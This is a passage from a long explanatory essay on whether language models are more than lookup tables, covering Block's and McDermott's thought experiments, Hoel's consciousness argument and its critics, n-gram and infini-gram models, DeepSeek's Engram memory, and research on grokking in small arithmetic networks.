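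To fill in the table, the conversion must still compute the model's reaction to every remark in every possible conversation. By the third ground rule, the model may have mental states when it reacts. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence and notes that making a table from a brain would create "uncounted googols of human beings", some of them in extreme pain and most of them mad. McDermott calls the conversion "perfectly mindless". That is true of the rules for rewriting the program, but it is hard to see why it would be true of the reactions that the rules require someone to compute. If those reactions are mental, the table is a recording of mental states, which his second rule was meant to exclude.

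McDermott considers the objection that unrolling replaces thoughts with mere dispositions to behave. He answers that behaviourism failed because nobody could finish translating a belief into statements about behaviour. The list of possible behaviours within a single hour is finite, so in principle someone could finish it. But even a complete list covers only what a believer would type, and Block's objection was that something could satisfy the whole list without thinking.

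Block anticipated part of this exchange in 1981, when he wrote that it would make no essential difference if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies from a psychological or physiological theory of her. In a footnote about a different device, he suggested that a system may lack intelligence because its states do not cause one another the way our mental states do. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a similar complaint about the tree. McDermott replies that the causal role of the tree's states differs only in detail from that of states in an ordinary program. The difference seems larger than that, because in the adding program the stored total from the first turn helps to produce the second reply, whereas in the table the first reply has no influence on the second.

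McDermott's argument does show that a table could contain replies no human author ever thought of, so it is a mistake to explain the table's stupidity by saying that its programmers did the thinking. Block's footnote gives a better explanation, which is that the processing is too simple.

### Hoel's argument from the table to the model

Hoel's argument is only about consciousness, which McDermott set aside. It starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory and data on a system's inner workings to predict what it experiences, then compare this prediction with an inference from what the system does or reports. For example, when a volunteer presses a button to report seeing a faint picture, the researcher infers that she saw it. If the theory links seeing to some kind of brain activity, the researcher can also use a brain scan to predict whether she saw it. If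 the predictions and inferences keep disagreeing, the theory is wrong.

Hoel and Johannes Kleiner had earlier argued that theories of consciousness face a dilemma. If a theory's predictions depend on inner workings and are independent of behaviour, someone can, at least in thought, replace the system with one that behaves identically but works differently. The predictions then change while the inferences from behaviour stay the same, so the two no longer match, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified before anyone does an experiment. If the predictions depend only on behaviour, as in the theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious, they can never disagree with the inferences. Hoel calls such theories trivial because no experiment could count against them.

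He applies this to a language model that is in use and whose parameters no longer change. The argument has four steps:

1. A mathematical theorem guarantees that a network with a single, extremely wide layer of units between its input and its output can approximate the model's outputs as closely as anyone likes. A lookup table can then reproduce the outputs of that network.
2. The table has no memory, no dynamics and no flow of information between parts. A theory could call it conscious only because of its outputs, and such a theory would be trivial.
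3. A non-trivial theory that calls the language model conscious must therefore rely on something the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers.
4. But any such feature changes along the way from model to table while the outputs stay the same. The theory's predictions then stop matching the inferences, and the theory is falsified.

Therefore, no theory that is both testable and informative can imply that the model is conscious. Hoel assumes that some theory of this kind is true and concludes that the model isn't conscious.

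*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) supports the second step, as it also treats the lookup table as a prime example of something with minimal potential for consciousness. The fourth step is more contentious, and it would exclude some theories that agree with Hoel about tables. One is the measure in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), which roughly divides a system's successful output over a fixed period by the amount of text it stores. As a table grows to cover longer inputs, its score falls towards zero. But Hoel argues that compression can't be the basis of a theory, because networks of different widths can compress the same outputs to different degrees.

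### Continual learning

An argument of this form might also prove that people are not conscious. Hoel thinks people can escape that conclusion because they learn all the time. A static table always gives the same output for the same input, but a person who hears the same question twice has changed in between. A static table therefore can't replace a person if researchers test for learning as well as for single responses. A theory based on learning isn't trivial either, because the brain can change without immediately affecting behaviour, so predictions and inferences can still differ.

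A language model seems to learn during a conversation, since it can use what the user told it earlier. Hoel replies that the program feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every turn. Given the same conversation again, the model would assign the same probabilities to its next words. He also argues that a system must be learning whenever it is conscious according to a theory, because a static substitute could replace it during any pause in learning. His result applies only to a basic model in use, so it leaves open whether a model might be conscious during training. He presents continual learning as necessary for consciousness, but not sufficient.

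Block's tree machine is an awkward case for this proposal. It keeps its place in the tree, so it can answer the same remark differently the second time, and its programmers could make the changes match what a person would learn in an hour. If keeping one's place counts as learning, Hoel's condition is very easy to meet. If it doesn't, a machine that never learns could replace a person for the length of the test, and the dilemma would apply to people again. Hoel says a substitute whose internal memory changes does learn, and he admits he has not ruled out every possible substitute for a learner.

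### Replies to Hoel

D'Costa (2026), in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, objects that nobody can make the swap. His example is Pythia-12B, a fairly small open model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and room for 2,048 tokens of input. The model takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table of its outputs for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. An inference is supposed to be empirical, so someone has to observe the system's behaviour, and nobody can observe a table that cannot exist. D'Costa concludes that there is no inference about the table for the theory's prediction to contradict.

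D'Costa also sees a double standard. Hoel suggests that the argument may not apply to people because a substitute for a human brain might be ill-defined or impossible to build, whereas substitutes for language models can be built by known methods. D'Costa replies that the table for a language model is well-defined but just as impossible to build, so if imaginary tables are allowed, tables for people should be allowed too.

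Hoel replied in a comment under D'Costa's post that a substitute does not have to be physically constructible. He argued that if physicists could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they would not keep the theory because the machine was too big to build. He added that the argument can use other substitutes, including the one-layer network and the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

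The reply works against a general ban on imaginary tests, but the other substitutes help less than Hoel suggests. The shortest program is by definition no longer than the language model's own, so it isn't too large to build, but it may well have a rich inner structure and isn't obviously unconscious. The table is the clear case of something unconscious, but nobody can build it. D'Costa's title, however, claims more than his argument supports. If a real system converses as well as a language model, its size shows that it has some inner structure beyond a table's, but this is far from showing that it is conscious.

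A more basic problem is that Hoel himself believes the table isn't conscious. So a theory on which the language model is conscious and the table isn't would be right about the table by his own account. It counts as falsified only if the researcher still infers consciousness from the table's replies after learning how the table produces them. The example of Jones, the chess player who copied moves from one grandmaster to the other, shows why she might stop making that inference. Hoel objects that limiting the evidence in this way protects theories from refutation, and that anyone who disregards all non-human behaviour has no reason left to think a language model is conscious. But someone can discount the behaviour of a known table and still take other systems' behaviour seriously.

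The blog essay *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* makes a related point with an imaginary dispute about water. Scientists agree to identify water by its appearance, and then someone produces pure ethanol, which looks the same but is chemically different. It would be silly to say this refutes the theory that water is H₂O, because the test was too crude, and a better one would use more of water's properties. The essay also argues that we can't conclude a system is not conscious just because no testable theory implies that it is, since consciousness might be real and still resist that kind of testing.

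An earlier essay by the same author, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, argues that Hoel excludes two positions by assumption. Illusionists hold that once science has explained why people report experiences and how the brain uses information, nothing is left to explain. Hoel's definition makes this view trivial, although illusionism leads to testable predictions about what people will report. Interactionist dualists believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, so they would look for its effects inside the system as well as in its outputs.

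Hoel answered that both positions are extreme and that neither supports the claim that language models are conscious. If consciousness is an illusion, he says, the models don't have it either, and a non-physical mind could hardly intervene in a computer without disrupting its code. His answer to the dualists is reasonable, but his answer to the illusionists is too quick. Many of them use "consciousness" for whatever produces the reports and controls attention in people, and a machine might have something that does the same job.

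### Consciousness and ability

Even if Hoel's argument succeeds, it has no bearing on what language models can do. Each substitution keeps the outputs the same, so the table would produce the same programs and proofs as the model. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether its author has experiences.

Hoel suggests that the models' lack of consciousness and their difficulty with unfamiliar situations may both arise because they stop learning after training. As evidence of this difficulty, he notes that the models of the time struggled to play Pokémon without special help and needed far more data than a baby does. Researchers can study these weaknesses without a theory of consciousness, and engineers might remove them by giving models a way to keep learning. By Hoel's reasoning, his disproof might then no longer apply, but that would not show that the improved models were conscious.

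## Word-sequence tables built from trillions of words

Block's and Hoel's tables are imaginary, but engineers have built real ones for language and spent decades enlarging them. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next one from counts of such sequences. N-gram researchers have moved from word pairs to ever longer strings, and their results show how much this lengthening can achieve. Marcus compared the progress of chatbots to the same change.

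### Counting and backing off

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), a group at Google, explain the method in a patent application called *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, with the phrase "The red wheelbarrow" as an example. Suppose a program has to estimate how likely "wheelbarrow" is after "the red". With invented counts, it works like this:

1. Count how often "the red" occurs in a large collection of text, say 1,000 times.
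2. Count how often the next word is "wheelbarrow", say 20 times.
3. Divide the second number by the first, which gives 0.02.

The program does the counting in advance and stores the results, so a prediction takes only a lookup and a division.

Suppose the text contains "my red" but never "my red wheelbarrow". Because the model multiplies the probabilities of successive words, a count of zero here would give the whole sentence a probability of zero. The model therefore "backs off" to a shorter sequence, dropping "my" and looking up "red wheelbarrow". If "wheelbarrow" follows 30 of the 5,000 occurrences of "red", the fraction is 0.006. The model multiplies this by a penalty for using less context, say 0.4, and gets 0.0024. If "red wheelbarrow" were missing too, the model would use the overall frequency of "wheelbarrow", with a further penalty.

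An n-gram model is slightly more than a lookup table because backing off is a rule, and with it the model can produce an output for sequences that aren't in the table. But the rule works only by ignoring part of the input, and it can't use the table's entries about a green wheelbarrow or a red cart to handle a red wheelbarrow.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2025) includes a sentence generated by a three-word model of Jane Austen's novels. In it, a man speaks "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Almost any three words in a row sound like Austen, but the end of the sentence has no connection to its beginning.

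### Why no collection of text is large enough

The obvious remedy is to store longer sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, contexts of ten tokens. A large training set has about 10¹³ tokens, so it contains at most one in 10³⁴ of these contexts.

That comparison makes the table look somewhat worse than it is, because nearly all the possible contexts are gibberish. Shieber's estimate that English carries about five bits per word implies about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, plausible sequences of ten words. That is still a hundred times more than the training set could contain, even if no sequence in it were repeated. Each further word multiplies the number by 32, so ten times as much text would lengthen the sequences the table could cover by less than one word.

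A blog post, *using google as language model* (2006), shows the effect on a small scale. It uses word counts from Google to predict a file of 1,557 words and measures the remaining uncertainty in bits per word. The last column converts that into the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty.

| Longest sequence in the table | Bits per word | Equally likely words |
|---|---|---|
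| 1 word | 13.73 | 13,620 |
| 2 words | 9.31 | 634 |
| 3 words | 8.96 | 497 |
| 4 words | 8.58 | 384 |
| 5 words | 8.55 | 374 |
| 6 words | 8.53 | 371 |

Going from single words to pairs improves the table's predictions enormously, while adding the fifth and sixth words makes almost no difference. One short file isn't enough to establish exactly where the gains stop, but Shieber puts the uncertainty about the next word, for someone who has followed the text, at 32 equally likely words, and the table isn't approaching that level.

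### Google's translation tables

"Large Language Models in Machine Translation" (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes n-gram models trained on up to two trillion tokens. The largest model stored 300 billion n-grams of up to five words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, so even a table of that size would hold roughly one in a trillion of them.

The table was only one part of the translation program. A separate model estimated how well each candidate English sentence matched the foreign one, and the n-gram model estimated how likely the candidate was to appear in English. The program multiplied the two estimates and chose the candidate with the highest product. A good table therefore made the output more fluent, but the program relied on the other model to preserve the meaning of the foreign sentence.

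Brants and colleagues also introduced "Stupid Backoff", a very simple way of backing off with a fixed penalty like the one in the wheelbarrow example. As the training text grew, the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of a much more careful method, so in this respect size did make up for a lack of sophistication.

Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. *Statistical Machine Translation with Local Language Models* (Monz, 2011) reports that the Google experiments gained about 0.5 points from each doubling of news text and about 0.15 from each doubling of general web text. The gains had not stopped, but at those rates a thousand times as much text, or about ten doublings, would add only 5 points with news and 1.5 with web pages.

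Monz also gives an example of an error caused by a missing sequence. His own system translated an Arabic phrase meaning "controversial press statements" as "press statements of controversial", because its table came from 630 million tokens of news text that did not contain the correct phrase. A bigger table probably would have contained it but would have lacked others. Anyone who knows that English adjectives come before nouns can order these words correctly without an entry for the phrase.

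### Sequences of any length

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) removed the limit of five words. Their index covers five trillion tokens. A conventional table of every sequence in that text would need at least two quadrillion entries, so they store the text and a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all the occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so the program can count them in milliseconds by finding the first and the last.

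To predict the next token, the program finds the longest ending of the text so far that appears in the index and checks which token followed each occurrence. For example, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times in the index, and the next token is always "Approach", as in the title of a well-known textbook.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a table limited to five tokens. When it could match at least the last fifteen tokens, it did so in more than 75% of cases. Such long matches were unusual, though, and in half of cases the longest match was six tokens or fewer.

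The program succeeded mostly at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases, and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College". It was poor at producing the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact, not just how a phrase continues.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the table's predictions with those of neural language models. They measured the results by perplexity, which expresses uncertainty about the next token as a rough number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, the table lowered the perplexity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4.59 to 3.96. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 4.41 with the table, which is better than the larger version's score without it. The improvement grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the index's size, much as it had in translation.

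However, the table helped less with new text. On Wikipedia articles written after the index was complete, the same simple averaging closed between 0 and 6% of the 13-billion-parameter model's gap to perfect prediction. It had closed more than 20% on the older test documents, though the two sets differ in subject as well as age, so the comparison isn't exact. A rule that adjusted the table's weight by the length of the match did better on the new articles, closing between 3 and 20% of the gap.

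Liu and colleagues also found that adding the table could harm open-ended text generation, because it made "odd mistakes" such as predicting completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then drifted off topic. They could not give a perplexity for the table alone, because it assigns zero probability to any continuation that never follows the matching words in its data, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite.

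### What a neural network does differently

One way to make up for a shortage of examples is to apply evidence about one word to others. Monz tested this with parts of speech. English has perhaps a million words but only 40 to 100 grammatical categories, so a table of category sequences is much easier to fill. He cut good English sentences into pieces of about three words, shuffled the pieces and checked whether each model gave higher scores to the better arrangements. The word table's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with BLEU, compared with 0.01 for the category table, because scores hardly differ between arrangements when a table treats all nouns alike. Using a separate category table for each word raised the correlation to 0.62, but someone still had to choose the categories.

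A neural network learns which words to treat alike and in what respects. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) proposed giving each word a list of numbers, adjusting the lists during training, and using them to predict the next word. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "cat" and "dog", end up with similar lists. Because similar lists lead to similar predictions, what the network learns from a sentence about a cat also changes its predictions about dogs.

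"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" gives the example that seeing "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" more likely. The second sentence changes six of the seven words, so the two share almost nothing that an n-gram table could use. If each of the six places had two interchangeable words, one training sentence would be evidence about 2⁶ = 64 sentences. With ten words for each place, it would be evidence about a million. The number of sentences that benefit grows exponentially with length, as does the number of possible sentences, so generalizing across similar words can keep up with that growth, while adding text to a table cannot.

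Modern language models extend the idea from single words to whole contexts. Their layers combine the lists for all the words so far into a new list, so a paragraph that nobody has written before can still resemble familiar ones. The translation program that found *chaton* for "kitty" also relied on resemblance, but its programmer had decided in advance to judge it by shared letters.

Sharing evidence between similar words can also cause errors. A sentence about a cat purring makes one about a dog purring somewhat more likely, until the network has seen enough text to separate the two. In names and quotations, a word with a similar meaning is usually wrong. This may partly explain why a table of exact sequences could still improve Llama 2.

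### A table inside the network

If a table is good at fixed phrases and a network at everything else, it makes sense to combine them from the start. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with a design called Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. At two of the network's thirty layers, the program consults a table as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far, treating variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same.
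2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each sequence into a row number. There are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences and far fewer rows, so many sequences have to share. The program uses several formulas for each sequence, because two sequences that share a row under one formula will rarely share under all of them.
3. It fetches the rows. Each contains a list of numbers that training has set along with the network's other parameters.
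4. It compares these numbers with the network's current internal state, which reflects the whole text so far, and calculates a "gate" between 0 and 1. It multiplies the fetched numbers by the gate and adds them to the state. If the numbers don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and they have little effect.

The retrieval is pure lookup, since the same three tokens always lead to the same rows. The remaining layers use these rows to help predict the next word, whereas an n-gram table's entries contain the next word itself. The gate opened most at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

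Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a "mixture of experts", a network that is divided into many parts, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, leaving most of its parameters idle. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and moved some of the idle parameters from the experts to the table.

Giving the table 20–25% of the idle parameters worked best at both sizes tested. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the training penalty on new text fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the correct token rising from 17.8% to 18.1%. Results worsened as the table's share grew beyond the best range, and at about 60% the model was only about as good as one with no table.

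They then trained larger models on 262 billion tokens each. The first two models in the comparison below each have 26.7 billion parameters in total. The third adds another 12.8 billion parameters to the table without doing more computation per token.

| Test (score out of 100) | No table | Table of 5.7 billion parameters | Table of 18.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
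| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Surprisingly, the smaller table improved scores on reasoning puzzles more than on general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table supplies familiar phrases early, so the network doesn't have to use several layers to work them out and the later layers are free for other work. In an earlier experiment, a language model given "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented "Wales" as a country, then as part of a royal title, and represented the person only at the sixth layer. In support of their explanation, the researchers found that the internal states at Engram's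 fifth layer most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the model without a table. This evidence is indirect, since similar states needn't do the same job, but it fits the scores.

Tripling the table improved scores on puzzles and school arithmetic but not on competition mathematics, and the programming score was lower. The researchers suspect that the larger table needed more training. There was only one model of each kind, so differences of a point or two could also be chance. In a smaller model, giving part of the table to four-token sequences made the predictions slightly worse, probably because it left less space for shorter sequences, which occur more often.

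Switching off the table in a trained model cut its TriviaQA score to 29% of the previous level, but its score on C3, a Chinese reading test, only fell to 93%. The TriviaQA drop overstates how much a network needs a table, because this model had learned to rely on one. A model trained without a table stored the facts elsewhere and did nearly as well on TriviaQA as the model with its table on.

Meta's researchers had already tried a looser kind of table. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes a store of several million pairs, each with a "key" and a "value". Both are lists of numbers adjusted during training. The network compares its current state with the keys, selects the few most similar and blends their values. Engram needs the same tokens to find the same row, but this network can process a new sentence using values it learned from other sentences. *Large Memory Layers with Product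 Keys* (2019) describes an earlier version, in which a 12-layer network with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer network and ran twice as fast.

Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and lost less than 3% of the speed. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables to a shared pool of memory. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) suggests that ordinary language models also form a key-value memory during training, in which some parts identify a sequence and others store it.

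### Why the mixture did better

The division experiment never tested a pure table. Even with every idle parameter in the table, Engram would still have had a network using hundreds of millions of parameters on each token. Infini-gram is the nearest thing to a pure table, and its index of 1.8 trillion tokens was almost as large as the two trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2. The difference between infini-gram and Llama 2 must therefore come mainly from what each does with the text, rather than from the amount of text.

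Critics who dismiss scale are largely right about n-gram tables. More text filled in more entries, but the method stayed the same, and each further gain took more text than the last. This history is also evidence against describing a language model as a larger n-gram table, since people built the larger table and it could not write a sensible page.

A table is more efficient when a short sequence always needs the same information, as "Princess of Wales" does. It becomes unworkable when the answer depends on the way many pieces fit together, because it then needs an entry for every combination. Levesque's Book B handles addition the way Engram handles phrases, with a small table for the recurring pieces and a procedure for combining them.

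## A small network that memorizes sums and then learns to compute them

DeepSeek's engineers decided in advance which part of Engram would be a lookup table. In an ordinary neural network, training determines how much the network memorizes and how much it computes. Researchers have followed this process most closely in a small network that learned to add.

### Photographs with random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that the same network can end up close to either extreme. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs from ten classes. It learned to label every training photograph correctly, and it labeled about 86% of new ones correctly. They then replaced the labels with random ones, so that a cat might be labeled a ship, and trained the network again with the same settings.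 It still labeled every training photograph as it had been trained to, but it got only 10% of new ones right, which is no better than guessing.

Random labels follow no rule, so the second network could only have stored them. Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that theorists had predicted that a model with enough capacity to memorize its training data would generalize badly. The first network had that capacity but generalized well. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks learned the remaining pattern and stored the exceptions.

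A perfect score on the training examples therefore doesn't show whether a network has stored them or found a rule. Testing it on new examples can show which. Looking for the rule inside the network is easier for arithmetic than for classifying photographs, where the rule is too complicated for anyone to write down.

### Filling in an addition table

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, here 113. For example, 110 + 5 = 115, which leaves a remainder of 2. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Researchers train a network on the answers to some of the pairs and test it on the rest.

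The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and nothing to show that 5 comes after 4. A table of the training pairs would help little with unseen pairs. If the table ignored the order of the numbers, it could answer 5 + 110 after storing 110 + 5, but with 30% of the pairs in training, this would cover only about 30% of the unseen ones.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of all division problems modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps, it answered nearly all the training problems correctly. It showed very little ability to answer the other problems until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on them became nearly perfect only towards the millionth step. The researchers called this delayed generalization "grokking".

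The delay grew quickly as the number of training examples fell. On a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never got past memorizing in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the answers.

### Adding by turning around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, or about 3,800. The dimensions they list imply about 227,000 parameters, roughly 60 per training pair, so limited capacity did not force the network to find a rule.

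The method the network found resembles reading a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives the example of 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock, where the answer is 2. Eight o'clock is 240° from the top and six o'clock is 180°, which add up to 420°. A full turn of 360° ends where it began, so 420° is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock.

A network can only multiply, add and apply simple functions, but two identities from trigonometry let it combine angles this way:

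cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 + 6 on the clock, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. They are −0.5 and −0.866 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6.
2. Combine them with the identities. The cosine of the total is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and its sine is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866.
3. Score every possible answer by multiplying its own cosine and sine by those of the total and adding the two products. The answer 2 has cosine 0.5 and sine 0.866, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the maximum. The answer 3 scores 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
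4. Choose the answer with the highest score.

With 113 positions on the circle, neighbouring answers would have almost the same score. The network avoids this by using five circles and adding up the scores. Each increase of 1 moves the position by 14/113 of a turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. The scores for 110 + 5 look like this if all the circles count equally, which is only roughly true of the real network:

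| Possible answer | 14/113 | 35/113 | 41/113 | 42/113 | 52/113 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 10 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

On the first circle, 10 scores almost as well as the right answer, 2, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. On the second circle, 10 is nearly opposite 2.

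The network still starts by looking up each number in a table with one entry per number. It then uses a procedure to combine the entries, as in Levesque's Book B, so it doesn't need a separate entry for every pair of numbers.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by deleting parts of the calculation. The network's predictions got much worse when they deleted any one of the five circles from its output, but improved when they deleted everything except the five circles, which cut the already tiny training penalty by 70%. When they removed only the ten quantities in the network's middle layer that correspond to the cosine and sine of the total on each circle, the penalty rose to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

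The description is approximate. A simple formula based on one circle closely fits 433 of the 512 units in that layer, and the others are messier. But the deletions are much better evidence than resemblance alone, because they show that the network's answers depend on the circles.

### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which circles the finished network used, they looked for them at earlier stages of training with two measures. For the first, they kept only the five circles and tested how well the network predicted. For the second, they deleted the circles and tested how well the network still did on its training pairs, which indicates how much it relied on stored answers. In the table below, an epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

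| Phase | Epochs | Penalty on training pairs | Penalty on unseen pairs | Penalty with only the circles | Penalty without the circles, on training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network's test results barely change while it gradually comes to rely on the circles instead of stored answers for the training pairs. What remains of the stored answers interferes with the circles' answers on unseen pairs, so the network improves suddenly on those pairs only once these remains are gone. Four other networks with different random starting values went through the same phases, though they used different circles and took different amounts of time.

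Krakauer and colleagues require this kind of evidence from inside a network for a claim of emergence. The jump in test scores is a late and rather misleading sign of the change.

### Why the stored answers disappear

By epoch 1,400 the network answers every training pair correctly, but training continues to change it. The training penalty never quite reaches zero, and raising the scores of the right answers always reduces it further. The easiest way to raise those scores is to make the parameters larger. But the training program also shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, a common technique called weight decay. In effect, this adds a second penalty, proportional to the sum of the squares of the parameters.

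In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training with both penalties strengthens whichever solution gets high scores from small parameters. Memorization needs larger parameters with every added training pair, while the circles need the same size however many pairs there are. With enough pairs, the circles need smaller parameters than memorization does, and training shifts towards them. The circles appear late because the network learns them more slowly, for reasons Varma and colleagues leave open.

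They reproduced the pattern in a simulation that contained no arithmetic, only two lookup tables. One table had correct answers to every problem, and the other was correct only on the training problems. When they made the first table more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation grokked. When they made it less efficient, or made both tables equally fast, the delayed improvement did not occur. The simulation supports their account of the timing, but it also means that a grokking curve alone doesn't prove that a network has learned a procedure, and evidence for that has to come from inside the network.

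### Taking the examples away again

If storing answers becomes less efficient with each added example and computing them doesn't, there should be a critical number of examples at which the two are equally efficient. Below that number, the network should rely on stored answers. Varma and colleagues tested this in three ways.

They first measured separately how large the parameters had to be for memorizing and for computing the sums. To get networks that only memorized, they trained them on random answers, as Zhang and colleagues had done with photographs. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger parameters to produce the same scores, while networks that relied on the circles did not.

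Varma and colleagues then tried to make a network lose the procedure. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks could add, then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs, all with correct answers. With the smallest subsets, the networks' accuracy on the other pairs fell from perfect to nearly zero, while their accuracy on the subset stayed perfect. The researchers call this "ungrokking". As they had predicted, the number of examples at which it happened did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

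Finally, they looked for networks in which the two solutions were evenly matched. They trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, such as 83%. This supports their theory less strongly, because the theory allowed for such cases but did not strictly require them.

Varma and colleagues admit that the idea of one critical number of examples is "oversimplified". A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with about 2,000 examples, but networks that had already learned to add kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. The result therefore depends on the network's starting point as well as on how efficient each solution is.

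Even so, the ungrokking experiment is direct evidence against the third premise of the argument against scale, that adding to a store does not change how it works. In these networks, having more examples favoured computing the sums over memorizing them, and removing examples brought memorization back.

### Size, data and weight decay

Adding parameters has a different effect from adding examples. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smallest learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger ones learned both with no delay between them, and still larger ones memorized the training problems first and generalized later. Song and Ye argue that larger networks both memorize and generalize faster, but the time they need to memorize falls more steeply with size, so memorization eventually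 comes first.

Storing the answers to half of the division problems modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits. From tests with random answers, Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a table would need about 55,000 parameters. Slightly smaller networks still got nearly all the training problems and unseen problems right. If the estimate is correct, these networks were too small to store the table.

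The delay also depends on the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues saw it when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalized at once, and with 10 or 20% it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Other settings shift these limits. Freeborn's slightly different two-layer network still showed a delay with 60% of the pairs. Song and Ye found that no size of network showed the delay consistently for the largest moduli they tried, which come with more training examples. The delay makes the change easy to observe, but a network can learn a procedure without it.

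The role of weight decay is less clear, but it is probably one of several influences that can favour a procedure over memorization. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other technique that discourages complicated solutions. But Power and colleagues' most dramatic example, the million-step run, used none. Varma and colleagues say their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that ordinary training also favours efficient solutions in some other way. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that without weight decay, grokking sometimes starts and then stops because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic leave many training examples with no influence on the parameters. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model that groks without weight decay and is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In Zhang and colleagues'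 photograph experiments, weight decay made little difference to accuracy on new images.

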